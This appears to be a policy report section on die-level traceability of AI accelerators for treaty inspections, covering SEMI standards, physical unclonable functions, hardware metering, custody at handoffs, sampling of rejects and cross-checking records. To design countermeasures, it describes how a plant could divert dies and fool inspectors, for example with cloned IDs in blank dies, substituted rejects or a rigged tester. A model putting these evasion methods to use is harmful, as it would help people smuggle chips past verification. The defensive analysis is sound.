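SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (T23, 2019) sets minimum requirements for a device ID that lasts from manufacturing to the finished system. It specifies how other firms can refer to a device, while E142 covers the device's location. T23 allows firms to use ECIDs, 2D codes or older methods, and it applies to both single and stacked chips.

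T25 concerns distributed ledgers, which are databases that several firms share, built so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. A blockchain is one kind. SEMI (2024) limits T25 to the supply chain after production at the device factory, so it is of little help between the fab gate and final test. When SEMI's Japanese committee voted on additions to T25 in March 2026, the equipment makers ASML and Lam Research objected that their existing labels were good enough and the benefits were unclear. Lam called T25 "a standard that is not intended to be used", according to SEMI's *Record of Line-item Letter Ballot Review by TC Chapter for Procedural Review* (2026). The committee ruled that the objections concerned labels, which T25 does not cover, and passed the additions.

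In April 2019, SEMI opened a separate, more ambitious draft, numbered 6504, to record the chain of custody as parts moved between firms. It then paused the draft to build consensus with other industry groups. One of them, a Global Semiconductor Alliance project on device security, accepted the concept. According to SEMI's *Traceability NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2023), the task force was ready to resume monthly meetings by November 2023 and had a one-year extension.

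Draft 6504 was never published under its own number. In February 2025 it was still on the list of open projects, but the task force behind it had permission to ballot a new draft, 7234. The committee approved 7234 in June by seven votes to none, and SEMI published it in September as T26. T26 seems to be 6504's successor, since it came from the same task force and does much the same job, although SEMI does not describe it that way in its minutes.

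T26 fits an inspectorate's needs much better than T25. SEMI's *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025) covers wafer fabs, wafer test, package assembly, final test and distribution, and it lists export compliance as a possible use. But the standard is voluntary, and Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, who chairs the SEMI task force, has seen estimates of at least $100,000 to connect one factory to such a ledger, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*. That would be a large sum for a small test house, though not for a plant that packages accelerators.

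### How far AI accelerators are traced

There seems to be no public figure for the share of AI accelerators that firms can trace die by die. Indirect evidence suggests that tracing is common within individual firms but not across the whole chain.

The claim that TSMC keeps a list of chip IDs rests mostly on inference. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that it must, because ECIDs have been standard for over a decade and TSMC needs such data to track yields and faults. TSMC has not confirmed this, so the title overstates the evidence. The argument is still plausible, because a manufacturer would struggle to improve its yield if it could not trace a failed package to a place on a wafer. Large processors also have room for a built-in ID, whereas small analogue chips often do not.

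The firms are at a much earlier stage in connecting their systems. Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, SEMI's chief technology officer, told Semiconductor Engineering that nobody had yet developed a system that uses a global unique ID to follow a chip through its life. The same article reports that packaging plants lag behind wafer fabs in traceability.

*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) summarises a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held on the subject in January 2026. Participants agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, and they did not agree on who should pay. In a joint session, cloud companies and chip firms set a modest first goal of drawing up a minimum list of data to record, to be followed by a trial. NIST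 planned to start on a prototype in mid-2026 and to report on it at a workshop in spring 2027. AMD, Intel and Micron were on the panel, but neither NVIDIA nor TSMC is listed among the speakers and panellists.

Large buyers may push harder than regulators have. At that workshop, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, 2026). Both companies, with AMD, had already announced Caliptra in 2022, an open design for a small security block that gives a chip a cryptographic identity. NVIDIA joined later, and in *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require the block in processors supplied to their data centres. The block would help a buyer confirm what arrived, but it would provide no information about dies that never reached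 a legitimate buyer.

### Why good quality records can be weak evidence

A quality engineer can generally trust the firm's own records, because the firm gains nothing by deceiving itself about a faulty machine, but an inspector has to consider that the firm may have written them to mislead.

The two jobs also tolerate different amounts of missing data. If a tracing system lost track of one die in every thousand, an engineer looking for a pattern of failures would hardly notice. But in the earlier example of 1,000 wafers, that loss would leave 64 dies unaccounted for, enough for about four clusters at the draft treaty's limit. In *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, John Carulli of the test-equipment maker Advantest argues that a system meant to support attestation, a firm's formal statement about a chip, should miss no more than about one die per million.

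A more basic difficulty is when the identity is written. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, says in the same article that his company is helping manufacturers assign identities during testing, once a die has proved good, because there is no point in giving one to a bad die. This is sensible for quality control but makes verification harder, because a die has no electronic identity if someone removes it before the test or a dishonest tester records it as a reject.

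A blank die is also more useful to a smuggler than one that already has an ID, because anyone with a working tester can write any ID into its fuses, including one copied from a legitimate chip. An inspector who reads the copied ID will find a valid entry in the registry. Someone would have to read both chips and compare their IDs to discover the fraud.

Changing an existing ID is harder. A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but not back, so a forger can only add ones. A designer can block that too by using two fuses for each bit, writing 0 as "01" and 1 as "10". Blowing the second fuse then produces "11", which is invalid. To rebuild a fuse, the forger would have to open the package and edit the metal with an ion beam, one chip at a time. Cankaya points out that a laboratory could look for signs of repackaging afterwards.

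The simplest remedy is to identify every die before it leaves the fab, including the dies that will fail. The foundry could do this electrically if it probed all in-scope wafers in its own plant, but some dies would be too damaged for it to write an ID to them. A visible mark avoids that problem. *Visual identification of semiconductor dies* (Butler, Butler and colleagues, 2019), a Texas Instruments patent, covers printing a unique mark on every die while it is still on the wafer. The patent doesn't show that any plant uses the method, and the front of an accelerator die is normally hidden after packaging because it faces down. But if the dies were marked, inspectors' photographs of the reject film could show which dies were there as well as how many.

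Even then, the list of IDs would be the foundry's own. One answer is for each firm to sign its own statements. In *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions describes a chain of digital certificates. The foundry signs a certificate for the wafer or die, the packaging firm signs one for the package that refers back to the foundry's, and the board maker does the same for the board. If a part fails later, the issuer can revoke its certificate, which makes the part harder to resell as good. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it was true, so a packaging firm could still sign a false report that a chip was rejected.

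Cankaya's proposal has a similar limit. TSMC would publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its ID records each time it added a batch, without revealing the records. If anyone changed an old entry, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would cost almost nothing and would protect past records from insiders, but it would not reveal chips that were never listed. Cankaya considers it far-fetched that TSMC left chips out of the original list, since it would have had to do so before governments had much interest in secret production. That is a fair reply for chips already made, but not for chips made under an agreement, when a government that wanted hidden chips would have good reason to keep them off the list from the start.

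Some in the industry accept that a firm's own word is not enough. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of AMD called for independent audits of records running from the wafer to the finished device. Such an auditor would mostly look for tampering and counterfeits, but would need much the same access as one tracing AI chips.

### Fingerprints in the silicon

An alternative is to derive the identity from the die itself, so that nobody has to write one. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between the transistors of any two dies, even dies from the same wafer. A circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a repeatable number.

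One common type uses ordinary memory cells. At power-on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which of its transistors happens to be slightly stronger. The resulting pattern differs between dies but stays mostly the same each time a given die powers on. In a step engineers call enrolment, a tester records the pattern at wafer probe. An inspector can measure it again after packaging.

A few cells will read differently from one reading to the next, so the inspector looks for a close match. Suppose the fingerprint has 128 bits. Two unrelated dies should differ in about half of them, or 64, with a standard deviation of √(128 × ½ × ½) ≈ 5.7. Two readings of one die might differ in about 10. If the inspector accepts up to 32 differences as a match, the chance that two unrelated dies will pass as the same one is below one in 100 million. This assumes that the bits are independent and evenly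 split between 0 and 1, which is only approximately true of real circuits, so designers normally use more than 128 bits.

A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the die in the package is the one enrolled at probe. If somebody takes a die before enrolment and an inspector finds it later, its fingerprint will match nothing on the list, and the holder can't simply write in a legitimate one, as they could with a blank die. But a PUF can't show that the list is complete. If the foundry enrols 60 of the 64 dies on a wafer, the other four will remain unknown until somebody finds them.

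The circuit takes up very little silicon. Shepard (2000) reported in *SiidTech Introduces New Silicon Fingerprinting Technology for CMOS ICs* that an early version needed about 3,000 transistors for a 128-bit identity, while an H100 has 80 billion. Most of the expense is in measuring every die, storing the results securely and reading them again later.

PUFs are in commercial use, though mainly in cheaper products than accelerators. *"Fingerprinting" chips to fight counterfeiting* (Matheson, 2015) describes how the MIT spinout Verayo put them in radio tags that a buyer could scan to check for counterfeits. Some microcontrollers also use PUFs to protect cryptographic keys. It is not public whether any leading accelerator uses one for tracing.

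Matheson overstates the case in calling the variations "effectively impossible to clone". Some PUFs accept many challenges, and an attacker who collects enough responses can train a model to predict the rest. Researchers have also copied the pattern of a memory-based PUF by physically editing a second chip, though this takes specialist equipment and would be a slow way to disguise thousands of accelerators. An attacker who controls the design could more easily add a circuit that plays back a stored response in place of a real measurement. Inspectors would therefore need some assurance that the PUF on the finished die was the one they had approved.

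A related method checks where on the wafer a die came from. Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated circuit authentication from a die material measurement* describes a test circuit whose signal depends on the die's material. The inspector compares the signal with the range expected for the wafer location on the label. A mismatch could reveal that the label gives the wrong location, but only if the material varies enough across the wafer to distinguish locations.

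### Locking a die until someone releases it

A stolen die still works even if it has an ECID or a PUF. Hardware metering, which lets a designer count or control the chips made from its design, tries to prevent that. In passive metering, the designer keeps a register of identities, and an unregistered chip on the market is evidence of extra production. In active metering, every die starts out locked, often in a way that depends on its own PUF, so that a key for one die will not unlock another. The foundry or packaging firm reads a number from the die and sends it to the designer, who calculates the key.

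If nobody defeats the lock, the number of keys issued is an upper limit on the number of working chips. This limit would be valuable to an inspectorate because it does not depend on yield or on anyone's count of rejects.

Secure Split Test, which academic researchers proposed in the early 2010s, extends the idea to testing. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each die generates a random number of its own and scrambles its test results with it.
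2. The foundry runs the wafer test but cannot tell from the scrambled results which dies are good. It sends them to the design owner.
3. The owner works out which dies passed and tells the foundry which ones to send for packaging.
4. The packaging firm tests the finished packages in the same way and again sends the results to the owner.
5. The owner issues a key for each package that passes. Without the key, the chip does not work properly.

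Under Secure Split Test, the dishonest managers in the earlier example could still submit a false result for a good die, but the die they kept would stay locked.

The burden would fall mainly on the test floor, where machine time is expensive and production would depend on two reliable exchanges with the owner for every die. The designer would also have to add the locking circuits, check that they did not slow the chip, and protect a database of keys that would be a very attractive target for attackers.

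An attacker who has the circuit layout and one unlocked chip can often find a lock's key by using software to rule out the wrong ones. Researchers have designed locks to resist this attack, but others have found new attacks on several of them. A foundry needs the layout to make the chip, so it already has it. It could also try to remove the lock from the masks it uses to print the circuit, but this would change the die, and an inspector could look for the change. There is no public sign that anyone uses Secure Split Test, or full active metering, to make AI accelerators.

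Life-cycle stages are the nearest thing in current designs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a chip that begins in a raw state with all its fuses blank. The tester moves it into an unlocked test state, runs the wafer tests, and later takes it through further stages to production. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, written for an open-source security chip, even treats the foundry and the packaging firm as untrusted with certain secrets. But these stages exist to protect keys and debugging features. Staff on the test floor can still see which dies are good, and nobody outside it has to approve each release.

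All of these locks were also built to protect a chip designer from a foundry or packaging firm that makes extra chips and sells them. Under an agreement on AI chips, the designer or its government may want the extra chips, and a designer that holds the keys can release as many dies as it likes. To restrain the designer, an inspectorate would have to hold part of each key, so that no chip could start without the inspectorate's consent. Few governments would give a foreign body that much power over their computing industry. They might more readily let inspectors compare the log of releases with the number of packages shipped, but the inspectors would then have to make sure that the log was complete.

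## Guarding the handoffs where dies can leave

Until accelerators have locks that an inspectorate can trust, a stolen die will work for anyone who can get it packaged. Inspectors therefore also need to watch the handoffs, because dies are easiest to take after one person has signed them over and before anyone else has counted them.

Makers of security chips, such as those in bank cards and passports, already guard against theft at their plants because attackers study stolen chips, including defective ones, to learn how to break the rest. Yen (2017), in *Site Security Target Lite For Sigurd Hukou*, sets out the rules at a Taiwanese plant that does wafer probe and final test. Under a policy called "zero balance", the plant traces every device until the device is shipped or destroyed. Each handover of devices, good or defective, needs an automated check or the acknowledgement of two employees.

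The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), which European cybersecurity agencies and industry wrote together, applies similar rules from wafer production to assembly. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) brings a version of them into the EU's certification scheme.

An inspectorate could copy much of this but should change who signs for a handover. Two plant employees sign, which protects the plant against a corrupt employee, but inspectors also need protection against the plant itself being corrupt. For AI chips, one of the two signatures should come from the inspectorate or from the firm on the other side of the handoff.

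### From the fab gate to the finished chip

There are seven handoffs between the fab and the buyer. At each one, both parties should keep a record, and inspectors should have something physical to check.

| Handoff | Records on the two sides | Physical check | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab to probe | Fab's release list; probe floor's intake list | Read the wafer IDs and count the wafers in each box | A wafer ID on only one list |
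| Probe to shipment | Wafer maps; packing list with wafer IDs and seal number | Camera over the packing bench; seal on the box | A wafer with a map but no entry in stock or on a packing list |
| Transit | Sender's dispatch note; carrier's pickup and delivery records | Numbered seal, weight and location tracker | A late box, a changed address or a different seal number |
| Receipt | Sender's packing list; receiver's own count | Inspector or camera present at opening | A short box, or a count dated before the box was opened |
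| Dicing and die attach | Wafer map and pick log; map of the interposer wafer | Photograph of the film after picking | More empty places on the film than dies on interposers |
| Final test | Assembly line's output list; tester's log | Count of packages going in and coming out | A package with no test result |
| Release | Test floor's list of passes; buyer's receipt | Read the package codes and a sample of ECIDs | One identity on two packages |

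Many foundries probe their own wafers, so inspectors may have to create the independent record at the first handoff by reading wafer IDs at the fab gate.

Weighing a box of wafers can show that one is missing without anyone having to open the box in a clean room. A 300 mm wafer 0.775 mm thick contains about 55 cubic centimetres of silicon and weighs about 128 grams, so 25 of them weigh about 3.2 kg. An ordinary warehouse scale would detect a missing wafer, but not a finished wafer replaced with a blank one, which weighs almost the same. To catch a swap, someone has to read the wafer IDs and look at the circuits when the box is opened.

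Seals have a similar limitation. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the box since it was closed, but it doesn't show what was packed inside, so the packing bench needs a camera or an inspector. The inspectorate should supply the seals, since a plant that buys its own could keep duplicates.

The alternative is to send people with the goods. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. The article calls this expensive, open to abuse and unworkable for products that combine dies from several sources. Accelerators combine dies in this way, but an inspectorate might still send escorts with a few randomly chosen shipments.

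A recent theft shows how long a loss in transit can go unreported. Lilly (2026), in *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*, reports that a truck disguised as a food transporter collected half a dozen pallets of NVIDIA hardware on schedule and left Oakland, California, for Texas on 29 August 2026. Investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County. The journey should take only a few days, but the Oakland police did not receive the theft report until 13 September, 15 days after the pickup.

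The shipment held finished products of some kind, not loose dies, but the remedy would be the same. The sender would notify the inspectorate of the dispatch and the expected arrival time, and the receiver would have to confirm delivery within a day of the expected arrival. If no confirmation came, the inspectorate would start asking questions immediately, without waiting for someone at either firm to notice the loss and decide to report it.

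Thieves can also redirect a shipment by altering its paperwork. At the Sigurd plant, staff can change a delivery address only through a controlled process, and the carrier has to support tracing. But Yen notes that either the client or the plant may choose the carrier, depending on the terms of trade. An agreement would need to specify which of them is responsible for a shipment in transit.

The Sigurd plant checks the quantity and identity of what it receives as soon as it arrives. For an inspectorate's purposes, the people counting should not see the sender's figure first, because someone who expects 25 wafers and is in a hurry may write down 25 without counting. The plant can still enter the sender's figure in its books first, as IAEA rules require, provided that the people counting don't see it until they have finished.

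Dicing and die attach happen inside one plant, so there is no second firm whose records could contradict the plant's, but the machines generate good records. Secrest explains that equipment reads the ID of each wafer or substrate as it is loaded and requests the matching map from the factory computer. The computer can therefore log every time a machine handles a wafer. In the honest version of the 1,000-wafer example, the film should have 44,800 empty places and the packages should contain 44,800 dies. If the film has 44,810 empty places instead, ten dies have gone somewhere else, and the plant should be able to show them or their fragments.

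At final test, inspectors should count packages by their codes rather than by tests run, because plants often retest packages that fail. A plant could also put dummy packages in the tray of failures in place of failed accelerators. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013) describes counterfeit packages with no die inside, or with the wrong one. An x-ray would show whether the right pattern of contacts was present under each die, but not whether the die worked.

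### Do people steal rejects?

There seems to be no documented case of anyone stealing rejected AI dies from a packaging plant and using them. The evidence that this could happen comes from other kinds of scrap.

The largest case with a reliable number concerns phones. Apple paid a contractor, GEEP, to shred old iPhones, many of which still worked. According to 9to5Mac (2024), Apple sent it more than 530,000 in the first two years of the contract. An audit then found that at least 99,975 of the phones GEEP reported as scrapped had been resold in China. Phones are much easier to resell than bare dies, which need a packaging plant. But Apple, a large and careful customer, still lost track of these phones because it relied on the contractor's word that it had destroyed them.

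Chip companies see the same risk in their own scrap. ERAI, which tracks counterfeit electronic parts, warns that recyclers may certify that they have destroyed factory rejects and then sell them back into the supply chain. It gives no cases or quantities. The American chipmaker onsemi says its controls are meant partly to keep product scrap off the black market. The Semiconductor Industry Association says manufacturers physically destroy every part that fails final test, often by burning it to recover the metals. That describes proper practice, so it doesn't really conflict with ERAI's warning about recyclers who cheat.

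Whole wafers may also leave a fab through carelessness. PC Gamer's *TSMC takes 'chip binning' to a whole new level* describes a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have found an intact wafer in a dumpster at TSMC's fab in Nanjing. It was a test wafer with dummy circuits and no customer's chips, and the post is the story's only source. If it is true, it suggests a fab can be less careful with material it considers worthless.

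The value of a rejected die also depends on demand. BGR's *Intel Is Reportedly Selling CPUs It Would Normally 'Scrap'* reports that Intel has begun packaging and selling dies from the edges of its wafers that it would once have discarded for missing even its lowest specification. If a manufacturer can sell such dies openly when processors are scarce, a government short of AI chips would probably find a use for rejected dies too.

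### Testing a sample of the rejects

In the 1,000-wafer example, counting the stored rejects would expose the dishonest managers, because the store held 896 fewer than the 20,096 in their books. The managers' obvious countermeasure is to add 896 blanks, which are pieces of silicon of the right size.

Showing inspectors a fake is a realistic tactic. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They allege that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.

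Inspectors don't need to examine all 20,096 rejects to find the blanks. Let N be the number of rejects, k the number of blanks among them and n the number that inspectors pick at random. The probability that they pick no blanks at all is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − k/N)ⁿ

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The approximation works well when the sample is a small part of the pile. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one blank, inspectors need P(miss) to be no more than 0.05, which gives

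n ≈ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − k/N)

With 896 blanks, k/N is about 4.5% and n is 66. With only 100 blanks, n rises to about 600. With even fewer blanks, the sample becomes a large part of the pile, so the last two rows below use the exact formula.

| Blanks among the 20,096 | Share of rejects | Dies to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 4.5% | 66 |
| 100 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| 17 | 0.08% | About 3,250 |
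| 1 | 0.005% | About 19,100 |

The third row matters because 17 dies would exceed the draft treaty's limit if each counts as one H100. If testing a die took three minutes, inspectors could test 66 in an afternoon, but 3,250 would take one tester nearly a week of running day and night. Sampling therefore takes little time if the aim is to catch a plant that diverts hundreds of dies at a time, but far longer if the aim is to enforce a limit of 16.

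The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose individual dies at random from the whole store. Testing every die on three randomly chosen sheets of film would be more convenient and also cover about 60 dies, but it would miss the blanks 87% of the time if the plant had put them all on 45 of the 1,000 sheets.

An inspector could easily spot bare silicon without an electrical test, because the dies lie face up on the film and a blank has no circuits. A more careful plant would substitute dead dies of the same design, saved from earlier scrap. These look right and fail the test, as rejects should. But a wafer map normally records each die's type of fault. If the map lists a short circuit in the power supply and the die on the film has a bad memory block, the inspector has reason to think it is a different die. A visible mark on each die would make the check more certain.

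### Good dies labelled as rejects

Managers could also leave the 896 good dies on the film, labelled as rejects, and collect them after the inspectors had gone. The count, weight, photographs and any marks on the dies would all be correct, because every die would be in its recorded position. The only false entries would be the test results, which inspectors could check only by testing the dies again.

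The same formula gives a sample size of 66 dies, which would probably include at least one good one. But an honest plant also rejects some good dies, for example when dirt on a probe card makes a working die fail. Suppose 1% of genuine rejects would pass a second test. A sample of 66 from an honest plant would then contain at least one good die nearly half the time, so finding one would prove very little.

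A larger sample of 300 rejects separates the two cases. Inspectors would expect to find about 3 good dies at an honest plant and about 16 at one hiding 896. If they investigated whenever they found nine or more, they would falsely suspect an honest plant less than 1% of the time and miss the dishonest one about 2% of the time. They would first need to estimate the normal rate of good dies among rejects, which they could do by retesting rejects at several plants.

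This retest should look for any die that could do useful work with its faulty blocks switched off, so the plant's own standard for a good die would be too strict.

In 2013 the Semiconductor Industry Association put the price of a tester at between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars, so an inspectorate would not want to buy one for every plant. If it borrowed the plant's tester, someone could alter the test program to fail every die the inspectors brought. A simple precaution would be to mix in dies that the inspectorate already knew to be good. If the tester failed those too, the inspectors would know not to trust its other results.

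### Witnessed destruction

Destroying the rejects under observation avoids much of this work. If a good die labelled as a reject is shredded with the others, the plant loses some of its own product, but nobody can use the die to break the agreement. Inspectors would not need to know which rejects were good, provided that every reject stayed in a guarded store until it was destroyed.

The security-chip industry has detailed rules for destroying scrap. The Joint Interpretation Library expects sites to keep a full record of every piece they destroy. Its example of a suitable process is a rolling mill that shreds wafers, dies and packaged chips until each edge of every die has been cut three times, while a camera records the work. For the most sensitive material, two authorised people must be present throughout. onsemi also has witnesses watch its scrap being destroyed, and checks weights at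 several points in the process.

Weighing the load would reveal a theft if nothing replaced the stolen dies. A full-thickness 800 mm² die weighs about 1.4 grams, so 20,096 of them weigh 29 kg, and removing 896 would leave the load 1.3 kg short. But a thief could make up the weight with blanks, and after shredding nobody could count them or tell them from real dies. Inspectors would still have to photograph the sheets and check a sample for substitutes before shredding.

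The shredder should preferably be at the packaging plant. Each trip to an outside recycler adds a shipment and a receipt, and the recycler's certificate is the kind of evidence that proved unreliable for Apple.

Manufacturers would reasonably object to destroying rejects, because engineers keep some to find out what went wrong, and a designer may later decide to sell dies it first rejected, as Intel reportedly has. An agreement could allow for both by letting plants hold rejects under seal for a fixed period, perhaps six months, before destroying them. During that time inspectors would have to fall back on counting and sampling.

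### Die banks

Dies in a die bank are tempting to take because they may sit untouched for months, and nobody is waiting to package them. A die bank can also be large. Huawei drew on a stock of TSMC-made dies for its AI processors, and in the running example, even 40 boxes of wafers would contain 64,000 die sites.

Sampling is a poor way to check so few boxes. If somebody had emptied one box out of 40, inspectors would have to open 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. It is better to seal every box when it enters the bank, check all 40 seals and weights at each visit, and open a few boxes at random to confirm that their contents are intact. When a box leaves the bank, a packaging plant should soon report starting work on its wafers, and if none does, something is wrong.

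### Engineering samples and partly filled wafers

Engineers need working dies to debug a new product, often quickly and before the normal paperwork exists. The quantities are small, but the dies may be among the best from the first wafers, and laboratories tend to keep them in drawers. Yen lists such engineering samples among the assets that the Sigurd plant has to guard, along with finished wafers and rejects.

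Samples can be tracked the way a library tracks books. A named person signs out each sample by its ID, with a date for its return or destruction. Inspectors then pick some names from the list and ask to see their samples. An engineer who can't produce one may have lost it innocently, but if a laboratory repeatedly can't produce them, it has a problem that balancing the production lots wouldn't reveal.

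On some wafers, the agreement covers only some of the dies. Foundries put several customers' designs on one wafer so that the customers can share the cost of prototypes, and such a wafer may contain six AI dies among a hundred others. The foundry should declare a separate layout for each of these wafers, and an inspector should compare the layout with the wafer itself to find any undeclared AI designs.

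A packaging line may also use only part of a wafer, picking 30 dies to complete an order and returning the film to storage with 15 good dies still on it. Any loss would be among those 15, since the order was filled correctly. The machine's log should show 30 picks, and a photograph of the film should show 30 empty places. If a die disappears while the film is in storage, the next photograph will show 31 empty places.

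### Rework and returns

Packages sometimes go back to an earlier stage in the supply chain. A plant may replace a faulty part on a package that failed its final test, or a customer may return an accelerator that broke in a data centre. Recording these movements as corrections to an earlier shipment can hide dies.

Suppose a customer returns 100 two-die packages and the plant sends 100 replacements. If the plant treats this as an exchange and records nothing, its shipment total stays the same, even though 200 more dies have left and 200 have come back. The plant now has 100 unrecorded packages, some of which may be repairable. It should record the returns as a receipt and the replacements as a new shipment. Inspectors can then read the codes on the returned packages and check that each matches an earlier sale. The warning sign would be a code that the plant had shipped twice without receiving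 it back in between.

### Steps passed to a subcontractor

When a plant subcontracts work, some rejects are produced at the subcontractor's site. onsemi requires its subcontractors to return dies or wafers, assembly trimmings and the units that fail assembly or test. At the Sigurd plant, the setup for each product specifies whether the plant or its client is responsible for destroying defective devices. Both rules are meant to keep each firm from assuming that the other dealt with the scrap.

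An inspectorate should treat each subcontractor as a separate balance area, even if it performs only one step. If a foundry sends out 1,000 modules for mounting on substrates and gets back 980 packages and 12 failures, eight modules are missing. A subcontractor that never returns failures also deserves attention, because no packaging step has a perfect yield. It may be sending back other material in place of its losses or receiving more modules than the foundry has declared.

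### The Trusted Supplier programme

Since the 2000s, the US Defense Department has run a custody system that covers fabs, packaging and test. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies that design chips, make masks, run foundries, and package and test dies, as well as the brokers who handle chips between those steps. In its *Trusted Supplier Program*, DMEA promises an assured chain of custody for both classified and unclassified chips, and protection against tampering and reverse engineering.

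An accredited foundry can hand wafers to an accredited packaging firm, which hands packages to an accredited test house, so that a part never leaves the trusted group. Each firm must document its work. Conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2023) describe the chain of custody as documentation of the full process of acquisition, transfer and handling, and later slides (NDIA, 2024) add that known accreditation criteria apply across the whole supply chain. The public descriptions don't specify seals, counting methods or the treatment of rejects, so the security-chip rules are a better guide to those.

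No public figure exists for what accreditation costs a company. Defense and Munitions reports that SkyWater, an American chipmaker, obtained accreditation for its packaging site in Florida, which also has a five-year Defense Department contract worth up to $190 million. That sum does not measure the cost of secure custody, because it pays for building and equipping a packaging line, and accreditation went beyond what the contract required.

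A commercial estimate gives a better idea of the running costs. In 2020 Infineon, a German chipmaker, considered using secure rooms at a subcontractor for the final programming and testing of its chips. An Infineon director told Semiconductor Engineering that the secure rooms would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The room and its machines cost more to use, and Infineon would have had to guarantee a minimum quantity and keep the capacity full. The company chose to put a cryptographic key in each chip instead.

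An increase of 150% would ruin the business case for a microcontroller. An accelerator takes much longer to test and might need far more than $3 worth of guarding, but it sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so the guarding would probably still cost a small fraction of its price. Scale is the greater difficulty. DMEA describes the government's needs as typically low in volume, whereas an inspectorate would have to cover the world's busiest packaging lines without slowing them down.

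The programme also relies on a powerful customer. Defense Department Instruction 5200.44 requires accredited suppliers for chips custom-designed or custom-made for a specific military use, so firms that want this work have to accept the rules. The requirement does not cover ordinary commercial chips, even when the military buys them.

The department has since broadened its approach. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, an instruction that took effect on 27 June 2025, continues the use of accredited suppliers for custom chips when such suppliers are available. For the department's wider needs, it lets each part of the department choose among accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" and other risk-based methods approved by its head. Evidence-based assurance means using information such as a chip's test results and security features to build a case that the chip is safe.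 According to the instruction, the department gets most of its microelectronics from a global supply chain and needs more than one way to manage the risks.

This change makes sense for a buyer that wants to know whether the chips it receives are safe to use. It would help an inspectorate much less, because tests on delivered chips can't show how many others the same factory made. To find that out, inspectors would still have to follow every wafer, die and reject through the plants that handle it, as in the older approach.

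## Checking one firm's records against another's

Inspectors can't watch every die being packaged, so for most dies they will have to rely on records. A firm that diverts dies will falsify its own records to hide the diversion. But several firms handle each die, and each keeps records for its own reasons, such as getting paid or clearing customs. Someone who controls one firm's records may have no control over the other firms' records.

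### What each party writes down

| Record | What it can confirm | How easily somebody could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry's shipping list and invoice | Which wafers left, for which customer, at what price | The foundry can change the list alone, but the customer's payment has to match the invoice |
| Packaging firm's receipts | Which wafers arrived | Easily, but the foundry's list will then disagree |
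| Tester logs | How many dies and packages went through test, when, and with what result | One result is easy to change; a whole shift is harder, because the times have to fit together |
| Substrate and interposer purchases | The most packages the plant could have built | Needs the supplier's help, unless the plant makes its own |
| HBM deliveries | The most packages with HBM the plant could have built | Needs the help of a memory maker |
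| Customs entries | That a declared shipment crossed a border | Hard to change later, but a shipper can misdescribe goods or not declare them |
| Designer's sales | How many finished chips reached paying customers | Auditors check the revenue, but not usually the number of each chip |

Records tied to a payment are generally harder to falsify than records a firm keeps only for itself. The 896 dies diverted in the running example would fill 14 wafers. The research group Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer from TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about $17,500, so a foundry that left 14 wafers off its invoices would lose about $245,000. That loss would matter to a commercial foundry, but a government that wanted the chips could easily cover it.

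The designer's sales are a poor guide to production over short periods. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 accelerators in 2025, after new US restrictions stopped it from selling them. Dividing that sum by the estimated cost of making each chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. These chips had been made but did not appear in sales, so an inspector would also need the designer's stock records.

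Customs entries are useful because each shipment should leave an export entry in one country and an import entry in the other. A growing share of South Korea's chip exports goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages Korean HBM with logic dies (Wang 2026, *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*). Inspectors would have to compare individual entries, because national totals are far too large to reveal a diversion. South Korea's chip exports were $56.4 billion in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). At roughly $500 per stack, the HBM for 448 accelerators would cost about $1.8 million, or 0.003% of that month's total.

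Customs entries also cover only what people declare. Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53000 banned American chips to China* describes a company that legally imported American chips into South Korea between 2020 and 2023. It then flew some of them to China in 144 trips without declaring them. The Korean import records were accurate, but there was no export record to compare them with.

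### Counting the parts that go with the dies

Inspectors can compare the number of packages a plant reports with the number of HBM stacks and substrates it has bought, because a stolen logic die still needs both.

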